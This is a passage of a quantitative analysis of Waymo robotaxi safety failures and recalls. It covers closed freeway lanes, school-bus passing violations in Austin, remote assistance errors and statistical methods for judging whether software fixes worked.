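On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for the closed lanes, along with another recall for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation of the driving system. The new one covered 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations, so the problem affects both. Waymo has reduced n to zero for now. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

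California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective actions work. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

The department acted reasonably in not waiting for a collision. Eleven entries without a collision are consistent with a crash probability of up to 24% per entry, even if all eleven were independent. With road workers on foot behind the cones, a much lower probability would still be alarming. The harm done by the ban is harder to judge. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many injuries its freeway driving would have prevented.

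### Twenty-four cars, far fewer closures

The two recalls describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars that entered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Freeways, details not reported | 8 |
| 9 November | Freeways, details not reported | 3 |

All 13 entries in the spring happened on three dates. If each date involved one closure, the entries came from only three independent closures. The number could be higher, since cars may have entered different construction zones on the same day.

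The autumn events were probably grouped as well. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the entry of three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. If that date is right, those three cars are among the eight, and the group on 9 November is separate. Alternatively, both reports may refer to the same three cars, with one of the dates wrong.

A Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, while the DMV called them recurring. Waymo's description is reasonable if one counts closures rather than entries, because a few badly understood work sites could account for most of the entries. But every car that enters a closed lane is a separate collision risk to the people working there, even if all seven cars entered for the same reason.

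The grouping also suggests a simple way to prevent repeat entries. If one car has entered a closure, the next car with the same software will probably enter it too, just as a second Waymo hit the towed pickup in Phoenix minutes after the first. The operator can close that stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as it learns of the first entry. This would have prevented 10 of the 13 entries if each spring date involved one closure and the cars arrived far enough apart for the operator to act after the first.

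However, somebody has to notice the first entry, because a car that has not recognised the construction zone cannot report it. Police or road crews could call the operator, or its staff could notice a car driving where other traffic was not. Even if the response took only two minutes, a car at 65 mph would cover 2.2 miles in that time, so any Waymo already closer than that to the closure would reach it before the instruction took effect.

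### Remote assistance as a second check

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. If the car stays put unless both it and the remote agent judge that it is safe to go, the encounter goes wrong only when both are mistaken:

P(both wrong) = P(car wrong) × P(agent wrong, given that the car is wrong)

In the invented example, the car is wrong in 1 encounter in 20. If the agent is also wrong in 1 in 20, and the two make their mistakes independently, both are wrong in 1 encounter in 400, and the accident rate falls from 1 to 0.05 per vehicle-year.

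They will probably not be independent, because the agent sees the street through the car's own cameras. Take the earlier case in which the car mishandles 1% of encounters in daylight and 41% at dusk, with a tenth of encounters at dusk, for an average of 5%. If the agent has the same error rates in the same conditions, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.9 × 1% × 1% + 0.1 × 41% × 41% ≈ 1.7%

That is almost seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two average error rates. The difference is the covariance of the error rates, which measures how far the car and the agent tend to fail in the same conditions. An agent who is wrong in 5% of all encounters is wrong in 34% of those where the car is wrong, which is when the operator needs the agent most.

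The car also has to ask. If it asks in a fraction a of the encounters it would otherwise mishandle, and the agent is wrong in a fraction h of those, the new mishandling probability is:

f′ = f × [(1 − a) + a × h]

| Arrangement | Mishandling probability | Accidents per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|
| No remote assistance | 5% | 1 |
| Car always asks, independent errors | 0.25% | 0.05 |
| Car always asks, shared causes | 1.7% | 0.34 |
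| Car asks in 80% of the cases that matter, independent errors | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Car asks in 80% of the cases that matter, shared causes | 2.4% | 0.47 |

Even a perfect agent could not reduce f below 1% if the car failed to request help in a fifth of these cases. The agent is not alerted when the software makes a mistake with high confidence, such as driving between cones that it has not recognized as a closure.

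The car loses only 100 minutes of service a year if it sends a question in all 200 encounters and waits 30 seconds each time. Staffing is harder, because the questions come at the same hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars would send 200,000 questions in 720 bus hours, or 278 an hour. At one minute per question, that keeps between four and five people constantly busy, and the operator needs more staff than that to avoid a backlog like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

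### The answer of 12 January

A school-bus encounter in Austin shows that the agent can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

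Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

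The Waymo handled the encounter correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. A month earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that every car in its school-bus recall already had the updated software, but an update cannot prevent this mistake if the car still accepts a wrong answer from a person.

The formula for two simultaneous errors does not apply here, because one wrong answer was enough to release the car. If the car referred every bus to an agent and always followed the answer, f would equal the agent's error rate, regardless of the car's own judgement. With an agent who is wrong 5% of the time, the invented accident rate would stay at 1 per vehicle-year despite the money spent on agents.

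The wrong answer came on a clear morning in full daylight, so bad light does not explain it. The four vehicles that had already passed may have made the bus seem not to be loading, but the NTSB has not determined the cause. One wrong answer also does not establish an error rate.

An operator could make a single mistake less harmful by changing the rule for when a car may pass a school bus. The rule could bar the car from passing while its software still detects flashing lights or a stop arm, or it could require a second agent to confirm the first agent's "no". Either change would leave some cars waiting unnecessarily behind parked buses. That delay seems worth accepting for a check that fails only when two judgements are wrong, although two agents watching the same video could easily make the same mistake.

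### A supervisor in the car

A trained supervisor behind the wheel can see the road directly and brake without waiting for a takeover request. If the supervisor catches 19 in 20 mishandlings in time, f falls from 5% to 0.25% and the accident rate falls to 0.05 per vehicle-year. The operator can keep driving the same mileage but must pay a supervisor in every car, which removes most of the commercial reason for a robotaxi.

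Driving on freeways with specialists behind the wheel can still make sense for testing. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue this testing after the California restriction. The cars can then still encounter closed lanes, and engineers can learn from what happens.

The supervisor's attention is the weak point. In the invented example, a car mishandles the scenario once every 5,000 miles, which is about 200 hours of driving at 25 mph. Someone working full-time could go five weeks without having to correct this mistake, and better software would make that interval longer. If boredom reduced the share of these mistakes the supervisor catches from 95% to 80%, accidents would quadruple to 0.2 per vehicle-year.

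The same problem affects comparisons with driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold for private cars, requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Suppose such a system had the flaw in the invented example. At the average US mileage, each car would meet the scenario 43 times a year. If drivers caught 19 of every 20 mishandlings, the rate would be:

43 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 ≈ 0.011 accidents per vehicle-year

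Each car would have one such accident about every 93 years, and its owner would have good reason to think the software drives well. But a million of these cars would mishandle the scenario about 2.2 million times a year, and their drivers would correct all but about 108,000 of those mistakes.

If the developer then removed the driver, accidents would become 20 times as frequent per mile. Moving the software into a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would also multiply annual mileage by 4.6. Together, these changes would increase the accident rate from one in 93 years to one every year.

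The supervised accident rate alone cannot predict this increase. The rate would also be 0.011 if the software mishandled only 1 encounter in 400 and the drivers caught none of these errors. In that case, removing the driver would not change the accident rate per mile. An insurer can reasonably set a premium from the combined record because it is insuring the driver and the software together. But a regulator deciding whether the car may drive alone needs to know which of them prevented the accidents.

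Tesla offers both cars that a driver supervises and a robotaxi, the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Miles that Tesla owners have driven with their hands near the wheel can show how often the software meets a difficult situation. To estimate how often it would mishandle one alone, the developer has to examine the moments when drivers took over. Some of those drivers will have intervened needlessly, so engineers need to replay each takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done without the driver.

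## Checking whether a fix has worked

Before an operator lifts its restrictions, it needs evidence that the engineers' correction works on the road. A sound check has five steps:

1. Name the cause precisely enough to predict when the car will fail.
2. Reproduce the failure in simulation with the software that failed.
3. Test the corrected software on those failures, on similar cases and on ordinary driving.
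4. Release it to part of the fleet first.
5. Compare mishandlings per encounter before and after the release.

Checking whether a fix has worked can be hard. In November 2025, Waymo updated every car affected by its school-bus fault, and a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the update had worked.

### Reproducing the failure

Engineers replay recorded failures in simulation and change one suspected part of the software at a time. Suppose they think a car drives past a stopped school bus because its software wrongly judges that the car is blocking the bus. They can remove that judgement from the replay and keep everything else the same. If the car now waits in 45 of 50 recorded failures, they have found the cause of those 45, and the other five need another explanation.

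The corrected software should pass the cases used to develop the fix, so failures that the engineers set aside beforehand are better evidence. If they set aside ten and the new software handles all ten, it could still fail in up to 26% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Handling all of 59 such cases would lower that limit to 5%, but an operator with a rare failure may not have 59 recordings.

Replays are also limited because the other road users repeat what they did in the original drive, even when the simulated car behaves differently. If the car waits where the original car drove on, a real driver behind it might pull out and overtake. Engineers therefore also need simulated drivers that respond to the car.

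### Regression

An update can break behaviour that used to work, which engineers call a regression. They look for regressions by running the old and new software on the same encounters. In this invented comparison of 10,000 encounters, the mishandling probability f falls from 5% to 1%:

| | New software correct | New software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old software correct | 9,480 | 20 |
| Old software wrong | 420 | 80 |

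The new software has 400 fewer failures in total, but the table also shows 20 encounters that the old software handled and the new software does not. Engineers should examine these 20, which the totals don't reveal, before the release because the new mistakes may be more dangerous than the old ones.

The comparison can find only regressions that occur in its encounters. If an update breaks 1 encounter in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. They can also consider what else the fix might affect. A car that has learned to stay stopped for a school bus might also stay stopped when an ambulance comes up behind it, so the tests should include a school bus and an ambulance together, even if the fleet has never encountered that situation.

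### The release of 20 August

The school-bus fault was itself a regression, which NHTSA's recall report 25E084 traces to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could now treat a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

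Getting out of the way makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out, and the new prediction method may have been better in most traffic. Tests of either part alone could have missed the fault, which appeared when the two were used together beside a stopped school bus.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring found this event, which did not lead to a citation. The company later linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.6 a week.

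A small early release could easily have missed a problem this infrequent. If a tenth of the fleet had driven with the August software for four weeks, those cars would have received 0.7 citations on average, with an even chance of none. Small early releases are better at catching severe regressions. In the invented example, ten cars together mishandle the scenario about twice a week, and an update that made mishandling ten times as frequent would raise that to 19 times a week.

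In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The hotfix was meant to make the cars prioritize staying stopped for a bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It also contained other improvements around school buses, so a later drop in violations would not show which change had worked.

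Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the remedy, so the filing did not change how they drove. The "update" and the "recall" in news reports refer to the same software, so reports that violations continued after an update and then a recall can wrongly suggest that two fixes failed.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

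In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin Independent School District reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began, an average of 1.5 times a week. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, these violations occurred between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

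Five of the incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the rollout began that day and continued until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. An assessor would need each car's software version, which NHTSA asked Waymo to report for every incident.

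At 1.5 violations a week, there would be 54 in a 36-week school year. Converting this to a rate per vehicle requires an assumption about the size of the Austin fleet, because the recall report gives only the national total.

| Assumed Austin fleet | Violations per vehicle per school year |
|---|---|
| 100 cars | 0.54 |
| 200 cars | 0.27 |
| 400 cars | 0.14 |

These are mishandlings, and none of those linked to the August fault ended in a collision. If the fleet had 200 cars, each car would pass a stopped bus about once every four school years, compared with ten mishandlings a year in the invented example.

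The true rate was probably higher than the table suggests, because the counts cover only the district's own buses and depend on someone reviewing the footage. The district has 519 buses, all with cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. It found the violations by reviewing its recordings after the Atlanta case, and its bus drivers had not reported them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

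### Thousands of encounters a week

Waymo has said that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the United States, Education Week (2026) reports. Dividing Austin's violations by that number would understate the city's violation rate, because the number includes encounters elsewhere. For example, if "thousands" means 3,000, then 1.5 violations a week in Austin would appear to be 1 in 2,000 encounters.

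But that calculation divides the violations in one city by the encounters in every city. If Austin had 200 of the 3,067 cars and the same share of the encounters, its cars would meet about 196 buses a week and illegally pass 1 in 130, about 15 times the rate calculated above.

The corrected figure is still only an illustration. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and Waymo may count buses for which a car does not have to stop, such as one driving along normally. Outsiders also cannot easily total the violations nationwide to compare them with the national number of encounters. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that the cars drove properly there or that nobody had a way to record violations.

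NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus and where the company had operated. The agency could use those numbers to calculate a rate per encounter for each city. If it also had the rate for human drivers, it could test the claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the November updates had made the cars better than humans at handling stopped school buses, as reported in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

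### Before and after the hotfix

Without encounter counts, an outsider can compare violations per school week, as long as the fleet and the detection of violations stay roughly the same.

The violations continued after the rollout. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The 13 December date may be wrong, because it was a Saturday. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one on 25 March. In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits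 Times.

The table is based on the assumption that schools closed for a week at Thanksgiving, two weeks at Christmas and a week in spring, and that the new school year began in mid-August.

| Period | School weeks | Known Austin violations | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 11.0 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 17 November (rollout) | 1.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 5.4 | 6 | 1.1 |
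| 15 January to 25 March | about 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 26 March to 9 November | about 21 | 0, going by Waymo's statement | 0 |

To test whether the hotfix helped, leave out the rollout and suppose that the rate did not change. Violations then follow a Poisson model with the same rate in both periods, and each has a probability p of falling in the later one:

p = 5.4 / (11.0 + 5.4) ≈ 0.33

The chance that k or fewer of K violations fall in the later period is:

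P = Σ K! / (j! × (K − j)!) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), for j from 0 to k

If the violation rate had not changed, one would expect 6.6 of the 20 violations across the two periods to fall in the later one, and the chance of six or fewer would be 49%. Austin's count up to mid-January therefore shows no improvement, but it does not rule one out, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a 73% drop to a rate 2.4 times as high. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, and its own logs could show a change that the public count is too small to reveal.

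After 14 January there was one known violation in about 30 school weeks, compared with six in the previous 5.4. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of such a drop would be less than 1 in 10,000. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the dividing date was chosen after looking at the data. Still, even if there were ten more violations that never became public, chance could hardly explain the remaining drop.

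The timing suggests that a later change did more than the November hotfix. Waymo may have released better software, given its remote staff clearer instructions or sent fewer cars past the buses. It did not withdraw its cars during school hours; according to Talk1370, it had rejected the district's request to do so.

The staged release could have provided a fairer test than comparing the periods before and after the update. If an operator assigns the new software to half its cars at random, both halves drive in the same weeks, weather and school terms. In the invented example, 500 cars with the old software would have about 96 mishandlings in a week, and 500 with software that had half the failure rate would have about 48, a clear difference. In Austin, at the average rate, the whole fleet would have had fewer than three violations during the rollout, too few to compare the old and new software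 using citations alone.

The choice of the "before" period also matters. At an average of 1.5 violations a week, about one week in 15 has four or more. A company that installs an update after such a week will probably see fewer violations the next week, even if the update has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The company can avoid the problem by comparing with the whole autumn instead of its worst week.

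### Silent weeks and school holidays

A week without a violation is weak evidence. If the old rate of 1.5 a week still applied, the chance of no violations in w school weeks would be:

P = e^(−1.5w)

That is 22% for one week and 5% for two. Two school weeks without a recurrence are enough to suggest some improvement, but showing a large one takes much longer. The table uses the rule of three and treats the old rate as exactly known.

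| Claim, at 95% confidence | Violations per school week | Silent school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | Below 1.5 | 2 |
| At least halved | Below 0.75 | 4 |
| At least 90% lower | Below 0.15 | 20 |
| At least 98% lower | Below 0.03 | 100 |

The operator in the invented example wanted a fifty-fold improvement, which is a reduction of 98%. Showing this from Austin's citations would take almost three school years. An operator can show it sooner by counting every encounter in every city.

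Gaps between violations should be measured in school weeks, because cars cannot commit these violations when school buses are not running. Austin recorded no violations between 19 December and 12 January, a gap of 23 full days. On the assumed calendar, that gap contained only one school week, so it had a 22% chance of occurring at the old rate. Counting calendar weeks would have put the chance below 1%, and the district might have concluded that the problem was over. The gap between 14 November and 1 December also contained just one school week, because of Thanksgiving.

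Counting calendar weeks over an eleven-week summer would make a silence that was certain to happen look like a 1 in 15 million chance.

Waymo's claim of no citations since March is better supported. About 21 of the 33 weeks from 26 March to 9 November were school weeks. If Austin's cameras and police worked as before, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.14 citations per school week, around 90% less than in autumn 2025. The remaining doubt is whether there were mishandlings that led to no citation, like the first known event of the August fault.

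### One cause among several

A violation after the hotfix could mean that the hotfix failed, or that it removed the August fault and the car passed the bus for another reason.

There is good evidence that some violations had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations in Atlanta since May 2025, so the earliest came before the August release. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by mid-November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault. Some violations may not have led to citations, but if they all did, about half of the 25 had another cause.

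Suppose that half was also the right share in Austin. If the hotfix completely removed the August fault, the rate would fall from 1.5 violations a week to about 0.78, for an expected total of 4.2 in the 5.4 school weeks to 14 January. If it did nothing, the expected total would be 8.1. There were six violations, which has an 11% chance in the first case and a 12% chance in the second, so the count gives little evidence for either case over the other.

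Engineers can tell the two apart by replaying each later failure and checking whether the car classified itself as blocking a priority vehicle. If it did, and drove on for that reason, the hotfix failed. Public information about individual cases is seldom enough to decide this.

| Violation | What is known | Caused by the August fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, earliest case | Happened before the August release | No |
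| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Car came from a side street and drove around the front of the bus | Possibly |
| Austin, 1 December | Lights had been flashing for nearly a minute | Unknown |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent gave the waiting car a wrong answer | No |
| Austin, 14 January | Bus was on a special-needs route | Unknown |
| Austin, 25 March | Bus was stopped for students | Unknown |

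Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some of the cars had not stopped before passing. Such a case would fit the recall's description only if the car had at least begun to slow down.

In early December, Hafezizadeh had offered Waymo a parking lot and school buses for further tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations followed. Waymo said the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", so it may not have been a test of finished software. Engineers would also have needed time to use the data.

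A session without failures would have proved little anyway. If each car passed a bus every two minutes, the session would have included 240 encounters. At the illustrative failure rate of 1 in 130, there was a 16% chance of seeing no failures. A parking lot may also lack the traffic that led the software to classify the car as blocking someone.

If the hotfix failed, engineers have to re-examine the cause they thought they had found, but if it worked on one cause, they should keep it and look for the others. The danger to children getting off the bus depends on all the causes, so the operator should not lift its restrictions just because it has fixed one of them.

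### The recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix.

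Whether a majority of incidents after the remedy means that the rate went up depends on the period NHTSA counted. About 13 school weeks passed from the start of the 2025 school year to the end of the rollout, and about 35 from then until the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole time, most would fall after the remedy even if the weekly rate had dropped by 60%. If its count ended in January, a majority after the remedy would mean that the rate had risen sharply.

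The total would help to settle this, but NHTSA has kept it confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing lists eight citations from Austin and withholds the number reported by Waymo. If NHTSA's total includes all 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by mid-November, at least 26 more must have followed, but only seven in Austin are publicly dated to that later period. Waymo's own monitoring could have found many of the rest. In that case, the quiet months in Austin would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

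NHTSA's definition is also broader than the recall's. Its information request covers any Waymo that passes a bus while the stop arm is out or while the bus is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or just finishing. The recall covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping and then drove on too early. A car could therefore add to NHTSA's count even if the hotfix worked as designed.

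Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue. That is fair for the scenario as a whole, since cars kept passing buses after the remedy, but it doesn't establish whether the August fault itself persisted. The NTSB's final report, which Koopman expects to take 12 to 24 months, may show whether it did in the Austin cases.

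## How long such gaps take to close

A developer needs time to repair a fault once its engineers have identified it, but much longer to reduce the combined rate of all the faults it has not yet found. In the earlier example with a total of 1.2 accidents per vehicle-year, one successful repair removes the large scenario's 1.0, but removing the other 0.2 takes up to 200 repairs.

### Repair times in the recall filings

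Waymo's recall filings give dates for the first delay. Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* counts the June freeway recall as the company's sixth, so the two filed in November 2026 bring the total to eight. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), about a utility pole, records the quickest repair, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about gates and chains, records the slowest. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives the dates of the latest freeway limits.

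| Problem | First known event | Interim measure | Remedy in every affected car | Known recurrence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle | 11 December 2023 | None listed | 12 January 2024 (32 days) | None in later recalls | NHTSA |
| Poles | 21 May 2024 | None listed | 6 June 2024 (16 days) | None in later recalls | Waymo |
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | None listed | 26 December 2024 (753 days) | None in later recalls | Waymo |
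| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 (56 days) | Yes, at least partly from other causes | NHTSA |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Weather and map limits the same day | Not confirmed | Yes, in May | NHTSA |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits in April and again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 (79 days) | Yes, from October | NHTSA |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Limits on 6 November, extended on 10–11 November | In development | Yes, on 9 November, after the first limits | Tiền Phong |
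| Officer hidden from view | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026 (182 days) | None reported | The Straits Times |

Six of the eight gaps have a completed remedy, and the median time from the first event until the last car receives the remedy is about ten weeks. In the invented scenario, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles operating without restrictions would have 44 accidents in 16 days, about 190 in ten weeks and more than 2,000 in 753 days.

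These times include finding the cause. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025, so the repair itself took less than seven weeks. Two of the six completed remedies, those for school buses and freeway construction, did not end the problems they were meant to fix.

### One pole, sixteen gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, required by a federal order, appears to describe the same collision and gives the speed as 8 mph. The car was damaged and nobody was hurt.

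The company began its analysis the next day. It concluded that this kind of collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently a rating of how much harm a collision with it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
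- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Because all four conditions had to be true, engineers could prevent the collision by removing any one of them. They worked on two, using new software to improve the car's response to poles and new maps to add the missing road edges. If each correction missed 1 pole in 20, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same pole 1 time in 400. All 672 affected vehicles had the new software and maps 16 days after the crash.

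Waymo's problem with hitting gates and chains took two years to close. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and sent Waymo a letter listing seven collisions with such barriers, the first in December 2022. Waymo then reported nine more that occurred between 28 February and 11 December 2024. At least one of these happened before NHTSA wrote its letter, so the agency's list was incomplete. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

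Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was updating its software when the investigation began. It released the final update on 7 November 2024, and the rollout to the whole fleet took seven weeks. The last known collision happened during that rollout, on 11 December, and the filing does not specify which software the car had. Waymo decided on the recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, four months after the last car had received the remedy.

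The difference may be partly because "gates and chains" describes what the cars hit rather than why. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, which could cover several faults. For example, a thin chain across a driveway is hard to detect, while a car may detect a swinging gate but wrongly predict where it will move. The pole filing, by contrast, describes a single combination of conditions.

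The barrier collisions were also rare. Judging by the fleet sizes in the filings, Waymo's cars accumulated roughly 650 vehicle-years between late February and mid-December 2024. They had between 9 and 15 of the known collisions, or one every 40 to 70 vehicle-years, which is close to the invented scenario's target rate of one in 50. An operator that has reached the target therefore has few new failures to learn from, and the next improvement may be slow. Waymo claimed only that the November release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions.

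### The officer behind the traffic

The hidden-officer fault involved memory. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, and stopped when an officer signalled it to. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* adds that it stopped fully at the stop line. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

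A matching federal report, Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a crash in Austin at 10:01 a.m. in May, though the public version omits the day. The other driver had entered the intersection at an officer's direction. The Waymo was moving at 8 mph and slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided. Both cars had to be towed, and the report lists no injuries.

This report mentions the police but not that the officer signaled the Waymo to stop. In its account, the car stopped and then proceeded once the cross traffic had cleared, which sounds like ordinary driving. An analyst searching crash reports for cases where a car disobeyed an officer could easily have missed this one.

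Waymo's analysis found that the software did not adequately retain an instruction while the person giving it was out of sight, Tiền Phong reports. A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a bus assumes that the order still stands, but software needs a rule for how long the order lasts. If the car retains a stop signal for five seconds and a long truck hides the officer for eight, the car moves too early. A car that retains the signal indefinitely may block the intersection after the officer has left. Engineers would have to test for both errors, which may help explain why the first cars did not receive the update until mid-September, about 130 days after the crash. Installation took another seven weeks.

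No report describes an interim restriction during those months. Waymo linked only this one collision to the fault, so the risk may have been small. Its cars accumulated about 1,400 vehicle-years between the crash and mid-September without another known case. The rule of three therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about one such collision per 460 vehicle-years. Waymo has not published how often its cars failed to retain an officer's signal without hitting anything.

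Recall 26E087 covered all 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November, the fleet had driven with the complete remedy for less than four weeks, or around 300 vehicle-years. For a failure this rare, going that long without a second collision is no evidence that the remedy works.

### Problems missing from the table

Eight recalls by one company are a poor basis for predicting how long the next repair will take. Waymo had finished the remedy before it filed six of the eight, so problems that engineers cannot solve are less likely to be in the table. Suppose five of a company's ten faults take two months to repair and the other five take three years. An outsider who looks at completed repairs after one year will find an average of two months, but the average for all ten faults is 19 months.

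Problems that Waymo fixed without judging them safety defects are also missing, as are problems nobody has noticed. The first known event may come long after the first actual one.

Other developers could be slower or faster. Waymo owns its cars and can install software in all of them within weeks, while a carmaker that sells to the public may have to wait for some owners to accept an update. A small operator would also take longer to collect enough failures to find a cause. Waymo's own fleet was much smaller than it is now when the first listed gate collision occurred in late 2022.

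### The Duane and Crow-AMSAA models

Reliability-growth models are the usual tools for the second delay. They describe how a failure rate falls as a product accumulates use and its engineers correct the faults that appear. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failure rates of several types of equipment against their accumulated operating hours on logarithmic scales, and found that the rates fell along nearly straight lines. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model in which failures occur at random, at a falling rate.

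In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures after T vehicle-years is:

N(T) = λ × T^β

The failure rate at that moment is the slope of this curve:

r(T) = λ × β × T^(β − 1)

The constant λ sets the scale. The failure rate stays constant if β is 1 and falls if β is less than 1. The growth exponent, α = 1 − β, measures how fast it falls. With an α of 0.5, the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of accumulated driving.

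If λ = 20 and β = 0.5, the fleet has had 200 accidents after 100 vehicle-years. That is an average of two per vehicle-year, but the current rate is one. An operator that published only the cumulative average would make its current cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

Crow's version also gives a way to estimate β from the times of K failures during a total of T vehicle-years:

β ≈ K / Σ ln(T / tᵢ)

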